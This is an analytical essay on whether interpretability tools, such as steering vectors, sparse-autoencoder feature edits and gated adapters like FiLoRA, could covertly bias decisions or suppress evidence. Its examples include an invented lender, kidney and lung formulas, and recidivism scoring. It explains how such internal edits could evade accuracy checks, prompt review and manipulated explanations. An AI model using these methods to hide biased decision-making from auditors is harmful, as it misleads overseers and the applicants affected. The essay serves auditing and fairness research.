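# Could control over a model's internal features be used to bias decisions or suppress evidence?

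## How a model's use of its features can be controlled

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Much of the work is a search for features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts, such as a patient's race or a repaid debt. Once researchers have found a feature, they can often turn it up or down while the model runs, which changes how much a decision depends on it. This dependence is called feature reliance, and internal control is any method that sets it from inside the model. Researchers have used internal control to stop a hiring model from taking race into account. The same operation could also make race count for more, or make a model disregard a repayment record that ought to count.

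### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adjusts each list using the surrounding tokens, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about loans than in one about rivers. These numbers, called activations, are computed anew for each input, while the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, are reused for every input. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) ran experiments on Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta that has 32 layers and computes 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

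A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point, h, in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many concepts correspond to a direction in this space. The further h lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Let v be an arrow of length one in that direction. Multiplying h and v entry by entry and adding up the results gives the projection p = h·v, a single number that measures how far h extends along v. If v is the direction for "repaid debt", an application with a spotless record should have a high p and one full of defaults a low p. The remainder, h − pv, is at right angles to v, but the directions of other features may not be, so p can also include a little of those features.

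The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features are directions. The weak version holds that some features are approximately directions, and the strong version holds that all or nearly all of them are. Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false for models of this type and the weak version well supported. The weak version is enough for internal control, at least for the features it covers.

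### Finding the direction

The simplest method is to subtract averages. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, wanted directions for race and gender. They took a set of short, artificial decision scenarios, about hiring or credit for example, whose text signals a person's race or gender either outright or through a name. They ran the scenarios through the model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

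v = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2), rescaled to length one

Whatever the two sets of texts have in common cancels out, leaving the difference between them. Karvonen and Marks also divide each entry by its usual spread before rescaling, which keeps a few very variable entries from dominating. The method needs little data. Braun used 250 pairs of examples per direction, each pair identical except for the final answer, such as ten dollars now or a hundred dollars in a week. But someone has to decide beforehand which concept to look for and have examples of it.

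A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without a chosen concept. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations out of a large stock of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, and each f is the strength of one feature on the current token, zero for almost all of them. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt h and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty makes the SAE represent each token with a small share of its features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. People, or another language model, then read the texts on which a feature is most active and propose a label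 for it. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and another responded to errors in computer code.

Training an SAE takes a lot of computing power, but an operator may not need to train one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists public collections of SAEs for the open Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and adds a new one for Qwen3.

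### Changing the activations

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, so that a chosen feature has more or less influence. The table shows the arithmetic for a direction v and projection p, where the operator picks the numbers a and c.

| Intervention | New activation | Projection on v afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + av | p + a |
| Ablation | h − pv | 0 |
| Affine editing | h + (c − p)v | c |

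Addition is the most popular of the three, according to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025). It shifts every input by the same amount, so two applicants who differed along v before the shift still differ by as much at that layer, although later layers may treat the shifted values differently. Ablation, which removes a feature's contribution from the activations, and affine editing both remove the difference, because every applicant ends up with the same projection. An operator can enlarge the difference by multiplying p by a factor greater than 1, which Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) calls multiplicative steering. Subtracting the projection twice, h − 2pv, flips its sign, and *MidSteer* (2026) treats this as a way to switch a concept for its opposite.

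Affine editing can be preferable to ablation, which looks simpler, because zero may not be a neutral value. Suppose one group's projections cluster around 48 and the other's around 52. Setting them all to zero would push the activations into a range where the model never operates. Karvonen and Marks had a similar problem with the Gemma-3 models, which plain ablation damaged so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. The researchers instead set c to the midpoint between the two group averages, which would be 50 in this example, and made the change at every token and every layer.

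SAE features allow the same kind of edit. The operator sets one feature's strength to a new value, which moves h along that feature's direction by the difference. When Templeton and colleagues forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Their edits to the code-error feature are more relevant here. When they forced it up on a correct program, the model invented an error message. When they forced it far down on a program with a misspelled variable, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the mistake, even though the mistake was still in the text.

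An operator can also build the control into the weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which retrains a model with less computation by freezing its original weights W₀ and training only a small add-on, the adapter. A layer that would have computed W₀x from its input x now computes W₀x + BAx, where B and A are thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers than W₀. For the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, the adapter took up about 35 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for the model, and an operator can quickly swap one adapter for another. An operator can also adjust the adapter's strength by multiplying BAx by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each kind of evidence its own gated adapter.

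### One application, three decisions

An invented lender shows what these operations can do to a decision. Its model scores applicants on three features and approves anyone who scores above 0.5:

score = 1.0 × repayment history + 0.5 × income − 0.6 × neighbourhood

The applicant has values of 0.8 for repayment history, 0.4 for income and 0.7 for neighbourhood. In this model, a high neighbourhood value counts against the applicant.

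| Internal setting | Calculation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.80 + 0.20 − 0.42 | 0.58 | Approved |
| Neighbourhood term doubled | 0.80 + 0.20 − 0.84 | 0.16 | Denied |
| Repayment history removed | 0.20 − 0.42 | −0.22 | Denied |

The application and the lender's stated rule, approval above 0.5, were the same each time.

A second applicant, from across town, has the same repayment history and income but a neighbourhood value of 0.1. In the unaltered model this person scores 0.94, which is 0.36 more than the first applicant. After the doubling, the second applicant scores 0.88 and the first scores 0.16, so the gap grows to 0.72. If the city's neighbourhoods divide along racial lines, the lender has widened a racial gap without changing any feature with "race" in its label. The same control can be used benignly to remove the neighbourhood term, which gives both applicants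 a score of 1.00.

The example leaves out much of the difficulty, because real models are not tidy sums of labelled features. The operator has no ready-made list in which to look up "neighbourhood". Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies of SAEs and treat a feature's label as a hypothesis to be tested on hard cases as well as on the texts that suggested it. Even an accurate label may not tell the operator enough. Anthropic points out that automatic labels describe the topic of the texts in which a feature is active, and the topic does not settle which way the feature pushes the output.

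Information is also stored in more than one place. An SAE may split one concept across several features, or a narrow feature may absorb part of a broad one, so an inactive "neighbourhood" feature doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that redundant pathways can make a feature look dispensable even when the model uses it, because ablating the feature leaves the decision unchanged if a second pathway carries the same information. Templeton and colleagues describe even their set of 34 million features as incomplete.

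Directions also overlap. If the directions for neighbourhood and income have a dot product of 0.3, then adding 10 along the first also adds 3 along the second. This overlap is one source of off-target effects, which are changes in behaviour that the person steering did not intend. The effect of a single direction can also vary across inputs. Braun cites earlier tests in which steering shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way on some inputs, even though the average effect was as intended.

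These difficulties matter more for explaining a model than for controlling it. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit changed the model's answer through a pathway that had been inactive before the edit. The experiment therefore failed to show how the model normally reaches its answer, but the edit would have been enough for someone who only wanted to change that answer.

### Other ways of changing a decision

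The lender could have used more familiar methods to reach the same denials. It could have deleted the repayment record from the input file before the model processed it, or added an instruction to the prompt to be strict with applicants from certain areas. Anyone with access to the file or the prompt could read the changed text, whereas internal control leaves the text unchanged. Karvonen and Marks describe the same contrast in removing bias. A developer can tell the model in a prompt not to use demographic information, or can edit the model's internals to try to take away its ability to represent or process that information.

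Ordinary retraining changes the model's weights, using examples of the desired answers to find whatever adjustment produces them. Nobody has to name a feature or know afterwards which features the model relies on. Steering starts from a named feature, leaves the weights unchanged, and stops when the operator switches it off. Adapters can be either kind of intervention. A plain LoRA adapter is a form of retraining that takes less compute, and it becomes internal control when a gate ties it to a particular kind of evidence.

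### Dual use

A technology is dual-use when the same capability serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The term is common in biology, where the World Health Organization's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* applies it to research that is meant for good but whose results can also be used maliciously or cause harm by mistake. Accidental harm matters as much as deliberate harm here, and WHO's *Q&A on governing dual use research* lists accidents, unintended misuse and deliberate misuse separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction for AI. As summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, malicious use covers people who set out to cause harm, and malfunctions cover systems that fail or operate outside their intended limits.

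At the invented lender, a manager could deliberately misuse this control by doubling the neighbourhood term to turn away people from one part of town. An engineer could cause harm by accident while trying to make the model fairer. If the engineer ablates the neighbourhood direction and it overlaps with the one for repayment history, applicants with excellent records could begin to be refused loans. The manager knows what the edit does and has a reason to hide it, while the engineer would gladly fix the problem but must first discover it.

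## The argument that this control is a dual-use risk

Chung and colleagues designed FiLoRA, the set of gated adapters, to keep models from relying on superficial cues. In their paper's impact statement, they warn that someone could exploit the same control to "intentionally amplify certain biases or suppress relevant information" in systems that make decisions. They don't explain how, but their experiments give some idea, because they shifted the model's reliance in the harmful direction as well as the helpful one.

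### How FiLoRA works

FiLoRA is for classification tasks in which the input mixes several kinds of evidence. One task is to name a film's genre from its poster and a plot summary. The plot is core evidence, meaning that it bears on the right answer. The poster's colours and lettering are spurious evidence, because they tend to go with certain genres but don't determine the genre. Two other tasks use recordings of actors expressing emotions, where the core evidence is mostly in the actors' expressions and the spurious evidence includes background details and demographic cues.

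The base model is an existing one, such as Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion weights, and its weights W stay frozen. Chung and colleagues attach several small adapters to it, one for each kind of processing, such as the meaning of text, visual appearance or sound. Each adapter contributes an adjustment ΔW, and a gate g scales that adjustment:

W′ = W + g₁ΔW₁ + g₂ΔW₂ + g₃ΔW₃ + …

A small separate network sets the gates from an instruction in ordinary language, such as "judge by the plot and ignore the poster's style." It produces one number between 0 and 1 for each adapter. Its only input is the instruction, so every film with the same instruction gets the same gates. The frozen weights still process the poster even when a gate is near 0, so closing a gate removes only what the adapter added.

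The adapters learn to respond to instructions because each training example has two labels, the correct genre and a proxy label based on superficial cues. Chung and colleagues obtained the proxy label by asking another model to guess the genre from features like the poster's colours and layout. Training rewards the correct label when the instruction favours core evidence and the proxy label when it favours spurious evidence. For a bleak family drama with a bright, cartoonish poster, the target would be "drama" under the first instruction and perhaps "comedy" under the second. The researchers could also add a weak term to the training objective that nudges particular gates up or down to match the instruction. A training run took two to three hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip.

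Chung and colleagues argue that the model learns one task, not two, because nobody tells it which label the training will use. That seems slightly overstated, since the instruction strongly hints at the label. One could also say that the model learns both a sound and a superficial way of answering, and that the instruction determines which one it uses. An operator who wants worse decisions could use the system to get them, whichever description is right.

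Focus Instruction Tuning, a text-only forerunner of FiLoRA that Lamb and colleagues presented in 2025, trains a language model to follow instructions about which features to use and which to ignore. According to Chung and colleagues, it was tested mainly on the model's outputs and lacks the separate mechanism for controlling internal pathways that FiLoRA's gates are meant to provide.

### What the instructions changed

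The gates do respond to the instructions. Between "focus" and "ignore" instructions they moved by 0.35 to 0.47 on average, depending on the dataset and the kind of feature. But a gate could move without affecting any answers, so Chung and colleagues also define a measure called Reliance Sensitivity (RS):

RS = | ∂ log p(y | x, I) / ∂g |

Here p(y | x, I) is the probability that the model gives to answer y for input x under instruction I. RS is the rate at which the logarithm of that probability changes as the gate g changes. With an RS of 0.184, moving a gate by 0.1 would change a probability of 60% to about 61.1% or 58.9%. The vertical bars make RS an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether the probability would rise or fall.

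| Measure | "Focus on core" instruction | Neutral instruction | "Ignore core" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS for core features | 0.184 | 0.112 | 0.069 |
| RS for spurious features | 0.071 | 0.098 | 0.153 |
| Core RS ÷ spurious RS | 2.59 | 1.14 | 0.45 |

The argument for a dual-use risk rests on the contrast between the "focus on core" and "ignore core" columns. The model was more than twice as sensitive to the core adapters as to the spurious ones when told to focus on core evidence, and less than half as sensitive when told to ignore it. Compared with the neutral instruction, "ignore core" cut sensitivity to core features by 38% and raised sensitivity to spurious features by 56%. The reduced sensitivity to core features resembles evidence suppression, in which a model disregards information that should count. The increased sensitivity to spurious features could amplify bias, because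 some of those features were group attributes. But the averages combine demographic cues with backgrounds and colours, so they don't show how much of the increase was demographic.

This control did not seem to weaken with model size. On the film task, the gates moved further in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL than in the 7-billion one (0.51 against 0.43), although two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

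These results don't show a harmful decision, because Chung and colleagues worked with film genres and acted emotions, where a mistake doesn't deny anyone a loan or a job. RS also measures sensitivity rather than harm, and a model can become more sensitive to a poster's colours and still name the right genre. Because RS concerns the gates, it captures how much the answer depends on an adapter, but the frozen weights may also be using the same evidence. The averages have no error bars.

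Chung and colleagues do not report accuracy under "ignore core", which is the most useful missing number. If accuracy fell sharply, the instruction would do real damage, but any routine test would expose it. If accuracy barely changed, fewer answers would be wrong, but a change in the model's reasons could go unnoticed for a long time. The dual-use argument depends on a case in between, where the instruction changes enough decisions to hurt people without anyone noticing.

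The film results also suggest a risk that doesn't depend on misuse, because under neutral instructions the model was already more sensitive to spurious features than to core ones (0.16 against 0.11). An operator who increases the model's sensitivity to a spurious feature may only be strengthening a bias it learned in training.

### Five premises

To get from film posters to a biased loan decision, the argument needs five premises:

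1. People can locate, inside a model, the considerations that matter to a decision.
2. Changing those considerations moves decisions in a direction the operator chooses.
3. The change can pass ordinary checks.
4. Internal control offers a misuser something that prompts and retraining do not.
5. Some people with access to the model have a motive to misuse it.

Deliberate misuse of the kind that should particularly worry interpretability researchers needs all five, but an accident needs fewer. For example, the engineer at the hypothetical lender who ablates the neighbourhood direction and damages the one for repayment history has no motive to do harm and no interest in whether a prompt would have been harder to detect.

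FiLoRA is only modest evidence that people can locate the relevant considerations. Its adapters follow broad divisions in the model's architecture, such as text and vision. A lender's file contains repayment history and neighbourhood in the same text, so adapters divided this way wouldn't separate the two.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide finer-grained evidence in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, a study of how models pick up a task from examples. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, and a new item to complete. The model got 66.0% right, but only 40.0% when they scrambled the examples so that no consistent relation was left. They then reran the scrambled prompts, replacing part of the activations at one late layer with the corresponding part from the run with intact examples. Copying 73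 of the 4,096 dimensions raised accuracy to 60.5%, recovering 78.8% of the loss, while copying the other 4,023 had no effect on accuracy. Most of the recoverable information about the relation therefore lay in less than 2% of that layer's dimensions.

The relation between a country and its capital is much simpler than a person's creditworthiness. The premise would be doubtful if researchers looked for considerations like repayment history in models that make real decisions and repeatedly found them too scattered, or too entangled with everything else, to isolate. It would also fail if the labelled features they found did not influence the decision.

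Tang and colleagues also tested whether an edit can move answers in a chosen direction. They took the small set of dimensions from a prompt about one relation and inserted it into a run about another. The model's answer followed the inserted relation in 58.8% of cases. This happened in 2.3% of cases with a random set of dimensions of the same size, 3.3% with a set from an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no edit. The researchers could therefore choose how the answer changed, though the edit failed about two times in five. They got similar results with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, and in a translation task where they switched the output between French and Spanish.

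A misuser could tolerate that failure rate, because someone who wants fewer approvals from one part of town only needs to shift the average over thousands of applications. The premise would be weaker if edits scattered decisions in all directions, or if models compensated for them. Compensation is plausible, since *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes a "hydra effect", in which a model reorganises its internal representations and keeps its abilities after researchers have ablated important components. If models did the same when an operator removed a repayment record, evidence suppression would often fail. Later sections cover experiments on medical, lending and hiring decisions, which test the premise better than experiments on capitals or film genres.

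The most common check on a changed model is its accuracy on a set of test cases, but Chung and colleagues give one reason to doubt that this is enough. They compared how well core features alone and spurious features alone distinguish the labels in their datasets, and on one of their two measures the difference was marginal. A model that relied on spurious features might therefore still score fairly well. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison used counts of the features involved in each instruction, not the model's own answers.

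Asking for an explanation is another common check, but Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that people can manipulate explanation tools to hide a bias. The resulting explanation leaves out race or gender and lists more acceptable attributes, although the underlying model hasn't changed. Reading the prompt may not help either, since Tang and colleagues, discussing possible misuse of their own work, note that changes to activations could be less visible than ordinary changes to a prompt.

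A paired test is harder to evade. If an auditor sent the invented lender two applications that differed only in neighbourhood, the doubled neighbourhood term would show up in the scores immediately, provided the auditor tested the deployed system with the edit switched on. The premise would be false if such tests were routine and reliably caught edits large enough to hurt people. It could easily be true at an organisation that checks only overall accuracy. FiLoRA describes safeguards, including evaluation against the original correct labels, and a later section examines how much they can ensure.

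FiLoRA is a weak example of an advantage over prompts, because its control signal is itself a prompt. Anyone who read "ignore the repayment history" in the lender's logs would recognize the manipulation. An operator who held the adapters could presumably set the gates by hand instead, leaving no instruction in the logs, but Chung and colleagues did not test this. They also argue that steering a finished model's activations often has fragile, short-lived effects, which is why they built their control into trainable weights. If they are right, a misuser may need a few hours of training, and could use that time for ordinary retraining instead.

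To refute the premise, someone would have to show that a short prompt or brief retraining does the same harm with no greater risk of discovery. The harm would then still be possible, but interpretability would have contributed little to it, and auditors would do better to examine prompts and training data.

The last premise is about people, and the technical literature offers less evidence on it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, observes that powerful corporations and institutions deploy most of them, and that interpretability methods usually require access to a model's internals. Anyone who misuses internal control is therefore more likely to be the organisation running the model, or someone on its staff, than an outsider who has broken in. The manager at the invented lender is one such insider. The premise would fail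 if fear of lawsuits or scandal always outweighed what such people stood to gain. But it requires only that some of them have a motive and expect to get away with it, so it is probably the hardest of the five to refute.

### Whether to restrict the research

Several general works on AI risk already list misuse among the dangers of interpretability. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a broad survey, puts it first in a short section on the field's potential risks. The survey argues, much as Chung and colleagues do, that people can use a method for locating and editing fine-grained features to align a model with human values, but also to invade privacy or make biases worse.

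Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue for people drafting technical standards, particularly in support of the European Union's AI Act. One entry, "Misuse of interpretability techniques", describes someone finding the neurons that encode safety-related features and turning them down, or censoring certain information. The catalogue also lists much the same operation as an experimental way of reducing risk. In that example, a model that gives health information has learned something false, and its provider finds and modifies the internal representation responsible. A provider could use the same tools to censor accurate medical information.

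These works show that informed people take the possibility seriously, but they add little evidence that it is likely. The survey bases its argument on what the methods can do. Gipiškis and colleagues say they don't rank the risks they list by probability or severity, and their entry on misuse cites one earlier work and no actual case.

The risk can go unmentioned in the checklists that accompany interpretability papers. A standard checklist for machine-learning papers asks what safeguards researchers have put in place before releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) answers that the question doesn't apply, because the paper is about interpretability and poses no such risks. Chung and colleagues also answer that their paper poses no such risks, a few pages after warning about misuse. Their answer and their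 warning don't necessarily conflict, because the question is about released models and data, and an adapter trained on film posters is hardly dangerous. But a checklist about releases has no obvious place for a method that becomes harmful only when a lender or a hospital applies it to its own model.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* raises a different worry, about power. If interpretability works only for those with access to a model, it can concentrate knowledge of the model in the institutions that already control it. Those institutions can also exaggerate small advances to make their systems look better understood than they are. But the report also says that methods anyone could use would help people investigate the models that evaluate them and contest their use. On this view, keeping interpretability research private could make matters worse, because a rejected loan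 applicant would lose access to the methods while the lender kept them.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of what interpretability can do for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use". They accept that steering can induce harmful behaviour as easily as it can suppress it, but conclude that the dual-use problem calls for responsible deployment and evaluation, and doesn't justify restricting the research itself. Their main reason is that openness lets independent researchers check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. However, they say researchers should weigh the harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, withhold them where necessary, and work with developers to fix a flaw before describing it in public.

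For biased decisions and suppressed evidence, the case against restricting research looks strong. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another, and this method is already known, so restricting publication can't remove it. Outside investigators also need interpretability methods to discover what an operator has done. Holding back selected findings makes more sense against the attackers Barez and colleagues mostly have in mind, outsiders who study a model's safeguards to get round them. It would do little to stop the manager at the hypothetical lender, who already has the model and the authority to change it. Responsible deployment is a more promising answer, but in this case the organisation that deploys the model is also the one most likely to misuse it, so someone else has to be able to check what it has done.

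## When leaving information out is fair and when it is suppression

Anyone who checks a lender's model has to be able to tell a repair from an abuse, and can't do so from the technical operation alone. Removing the neighbourhood term from the invented lender's model and removing repayment history are both ablations, but most people would call the first a remedy and the second a harm. They are relying on a view about what a loan decision should depend on, and the model doesn't contain that view.

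### Two definitions

An edit suppresses evidence if it makes a decision respond less to information that should count. An auditor can measure this loss of response with a paired test. In the lender's unaltered model, lowering repayment history from 0.8 to 0.3 lowers the score by 0.5, but after the edit the same change has no effect on the score.

Whether information should count in a decision is a judgement. A reasonable rule is that it should count if it helps answer the question the decision is meant to answer and no legitimate authority has ruled it out. It is fair to leave out information that fails either condition. An applicant's star sign fails the first. A defendant's private letter to a lawyer may be very informative, but it fails the second because the law keeps it out of court.

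Bias amplification means making a model's decisions depend more on a group attribute, or differ more between groups, than they would in the unaltered model. This definition leaves open whether the change is wrong. It usually is, but the case of sex and reoffending below may be an exception.

### Measuring bias amplification

The standard measure of amplification comes from image recognition. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Women made up about two thirds of the people cooking in the training photographs and 84% of them in the model's labels. They defined amplification as this rise in a group's share, averaged over all activities.

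The 2017 measure of bias goes wrong when one group is much larger than the other, as Wang and Russakovsky (2021) showed in *Directional Bias Amplification*. In one collection of photographs, men made up about 71% of the people but appeared in only 56% of the photographs with ovens, so ovens were associated with women. The measure treated ovens as a male object because men appeared in more than half of those photographs. When the model exaggerated the association with women, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

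The 2017 measure also mixes up two errors, guessing the activity from the person's gender and guessing the gender from the activity. For a lender that already knows who is applying, only the first kind matters. Wang and Russakovsky's version for that kind, with a single outcome to predict, is:

BiasAmp = average over groups of ± [P(predicted outcome | group) − P(true outcome | group)]

The sign is plus if the group is positively associated with the outcome in the data, and minus if it is negatively associated. In the paper's example, 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men are painting. Suppose a model labels 36 of the women and 6 of the men as painting. The women's rate rises from 0.75 to 0.90, which contributes +0.15. The men's rate falls from 0.25 to 0.15, and the minus sign turns this change of −0.10 into +0.10. The average is 0.125. A model that erred by the same amounts in the other direction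 would score −0.125.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for English language learners, uses a simpler formula that subtracts the gap between groups in the data from the gap in the model. Here that gives 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, twice the other figure, because this formula adds the two shifts instead of averaging them.

An auditor can apply the measure to internal control by replacing the true rates with the unaltered model's rates. If the lender's model approved 70% of applicants from across town and 50% of those from nearby before an edit, and 72% and 20% after it, the amplification is (2 + 30) ÷ 2, or 16 percentage points.

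An amplification score of zero is weak evidence that a model is fair. Wang and Russakovsky applied their measure to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Amplification was close to zero at almost every cutoff, yet the tool wrongly labelled people as high risk at very different rates in the two racial groups they compared. The measure only detects whether a model exaggerates patterns in its data, and arrest records may already reflect biased policing. Because the score is an average, shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. It can also vary a lot between equally accurate training runs. Of 48 recent fairness papers that Wang and Russakovsky checked, 25 reported results without error bars.

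Fairness measures may also fail to detect evidence suppression through internal control. Suppose the lender stopped using repayment history and drew lots within each neighbourhood, keeping the old approval rates. BiasAmp would be zero, although careful borrowers would have lost the benefit of their records. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a similar problem in redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by area. A bank could estimate risk from neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. Its scores could still be calibrated, meaning that applicants with the same score default equally often whatever their race, but the bank would turn away creditworthy people because of where they live.

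### Race in kidney and lung formulas

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Black patients have higher creatinine on average, and for years the standard formulas corrected for this by raising their estimates by around 16% to 21% (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*). A higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys, so Black patients had to be sicker than other patients to qualify for a transplant list.

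In 2021 a task force from two American kidney organisations recommended a formula that leaves out race, and the national transplant network made it mandatory for transplant listing in July 2022. The network later ordered hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whose listing the old formula had delayed. By June 2025 the correction had moved 21,119 people up the list, as Lapid reported for Reuters, and it was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. Transplant rates for other patients did not change significantly, though Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, told Oza that a growing supply of kidneys may explain that.

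Turning a feature off was a remedy here, but Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that race was evidence that should have counted. Williams says that the old formulas led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients whose directly measured kidney function was the same, and that the new one would remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults. The new formula does underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in everyone else, both by a little under 4 units on a scale where healthy adults are often around 100. However, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a large study in England, found that dropping the factor for Black patients did not significantly reduce accuracy for them.

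In the same study, formulas that include cystatin C, a second substance in the blood, showed no evidence of a difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. Race had been a proxy for something doctors could measure more directly. Leaving out a crude proxy is much easier to justify when better evidence can replace it.

Lung function is a less clear case. The older equations predicted lower lung function for healthy Black people, so a low reading looked closer to normal. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society, the professional body for lung specialists, recommended a single equation for everyone. Adjusting for race did not improve prediction of clinical events, according to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*.

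Removing race means that more Black patients receive a finding of impaired lungs, which helps or hurts them depending on what the finding is used for. Disability payments to Black veterans in the United States are projected to rise by more than $1 billion a year, but about 750,000 more Black adults would also fail the medical standard for firefighters. *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* (2024) notes that the Department of Veterans Affairs expects smaller effects. Authority is also more scattered than in the kidney case, because the society can only make recommendations and each institution decides for itself. A committee at one veterans' hospital objected to how the veterans' health system had adopted the equation, and List, Au and colleagues (2024) defended the process in a published reply.

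### Sex and reoffending

A rule against using a group attribute to predict reoffending can hurt the group it is meant to protect. Corbett-Davies and Goel looked at COMPAS scores, which don't take sex into account, in Broward County, Florida. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a seven were about as likely to reoffend as men with a five. A judge who relied on the score would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

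Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court accepted this in 2016, reasoning that it makes the estimates more accurate. The defendant, Eric Loomis, had argued that using gender violated due process, and the court did not rule on equal protection. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) quotes a test from an earlier US Supreme Court case, under which a government that classifies people by sex must have an important objective and show that the classification is substantially related to it.

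An invented example shows how the common standards of fairness can conflict. A court has 100 men and 100 women awaiting trial. Sixty of the men have long criminal records, and 36 of those 60 would reoffend if released, as would 4 of the other 40 men. Forty of the women have long records, and 16 of those 40 would reoffend if released, as would 4 of the other 60 women. The table compares four rules the court could adopt. If a rule detains only some of the men with long records, the court picks them at random.

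| Rule | Men detained | Women detained | Detained among men who would not reoffend | Detained among women who would not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a long record | 60 | 40 | 24 of 60 (40%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| 40 men and 40 women with long records | 40 | 40 | 16 of 60 (27%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| 45 men and 40 women with long records | 45 | 40 | 18 of 60 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
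| Everyone whose risk is above 50%, counting sex | 60 | 0 | 24 of 60 (40%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |

Someone who thinks the court should ignore a person's sex will choose the first rule. Achieving equal approval rates, meaning the same share of each sex is released, requires the second. The third equalizes only one error rate, the share of people detained among those who would not have reoffended. The opposite error stays unequal, since the third rule releases 13 of the 40 men who would reoffend and 4 of the 20 women who would. It also releases 15 men with a 60% risk while detaining 40 women with a 40% risk.

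Corbett-Davies and Goel would generally prefer the fourth rule, because it treats people with similar risks alike. But it also amplifies bias as defined above, since it widens the gap in detention rates from 20 percentage points under the first rule to 60. A man could also fairly complain that a woman with the same record was released.

A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's attribute been different. The fourth rule fails this test because a man with a long record would have gone free had he been a woman. The first rule passes if the person's record would have been the same. But if the police stop men more readily than women, the same person might have had a shorter record as a woman, and then the first rule fails too. To apply this standard, someone has to decide which parts of a person's life would have been different, and data alone is rarely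 enough to decide that.

More careful design won't remove the conflict, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in a general form in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Except in special cases, a risk score that is calibrated for two groups cannot have the same average in both groups for people who reoffend and also for people who don't.

This complicates any plan to ablate sex or race from a model and call the result fair. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has concentrated too much on treating groups identically, when some situations call for recognising differences between them. An ablation that runs on every input removes the information in those situations too.

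### A college name and a criminal record

Historically Black colleges are American colleges founded to educate Black students when most others shut them out, so the name of one on a CV is both a credential and a clue to the applicant's race. Hiding the name could protect an applicant from a prejudiced recruiter, but it could also deny them credit for attending a strong engineering programme. The employer decides whether to hide it, within the limits of discrimination law, and the sensible aim is to remove the racial clue while keeping the degree, the subject and the grades. Whether internal control can separate the clue from the credential has to be tested, and a later section covers an experiment with college affiliations.

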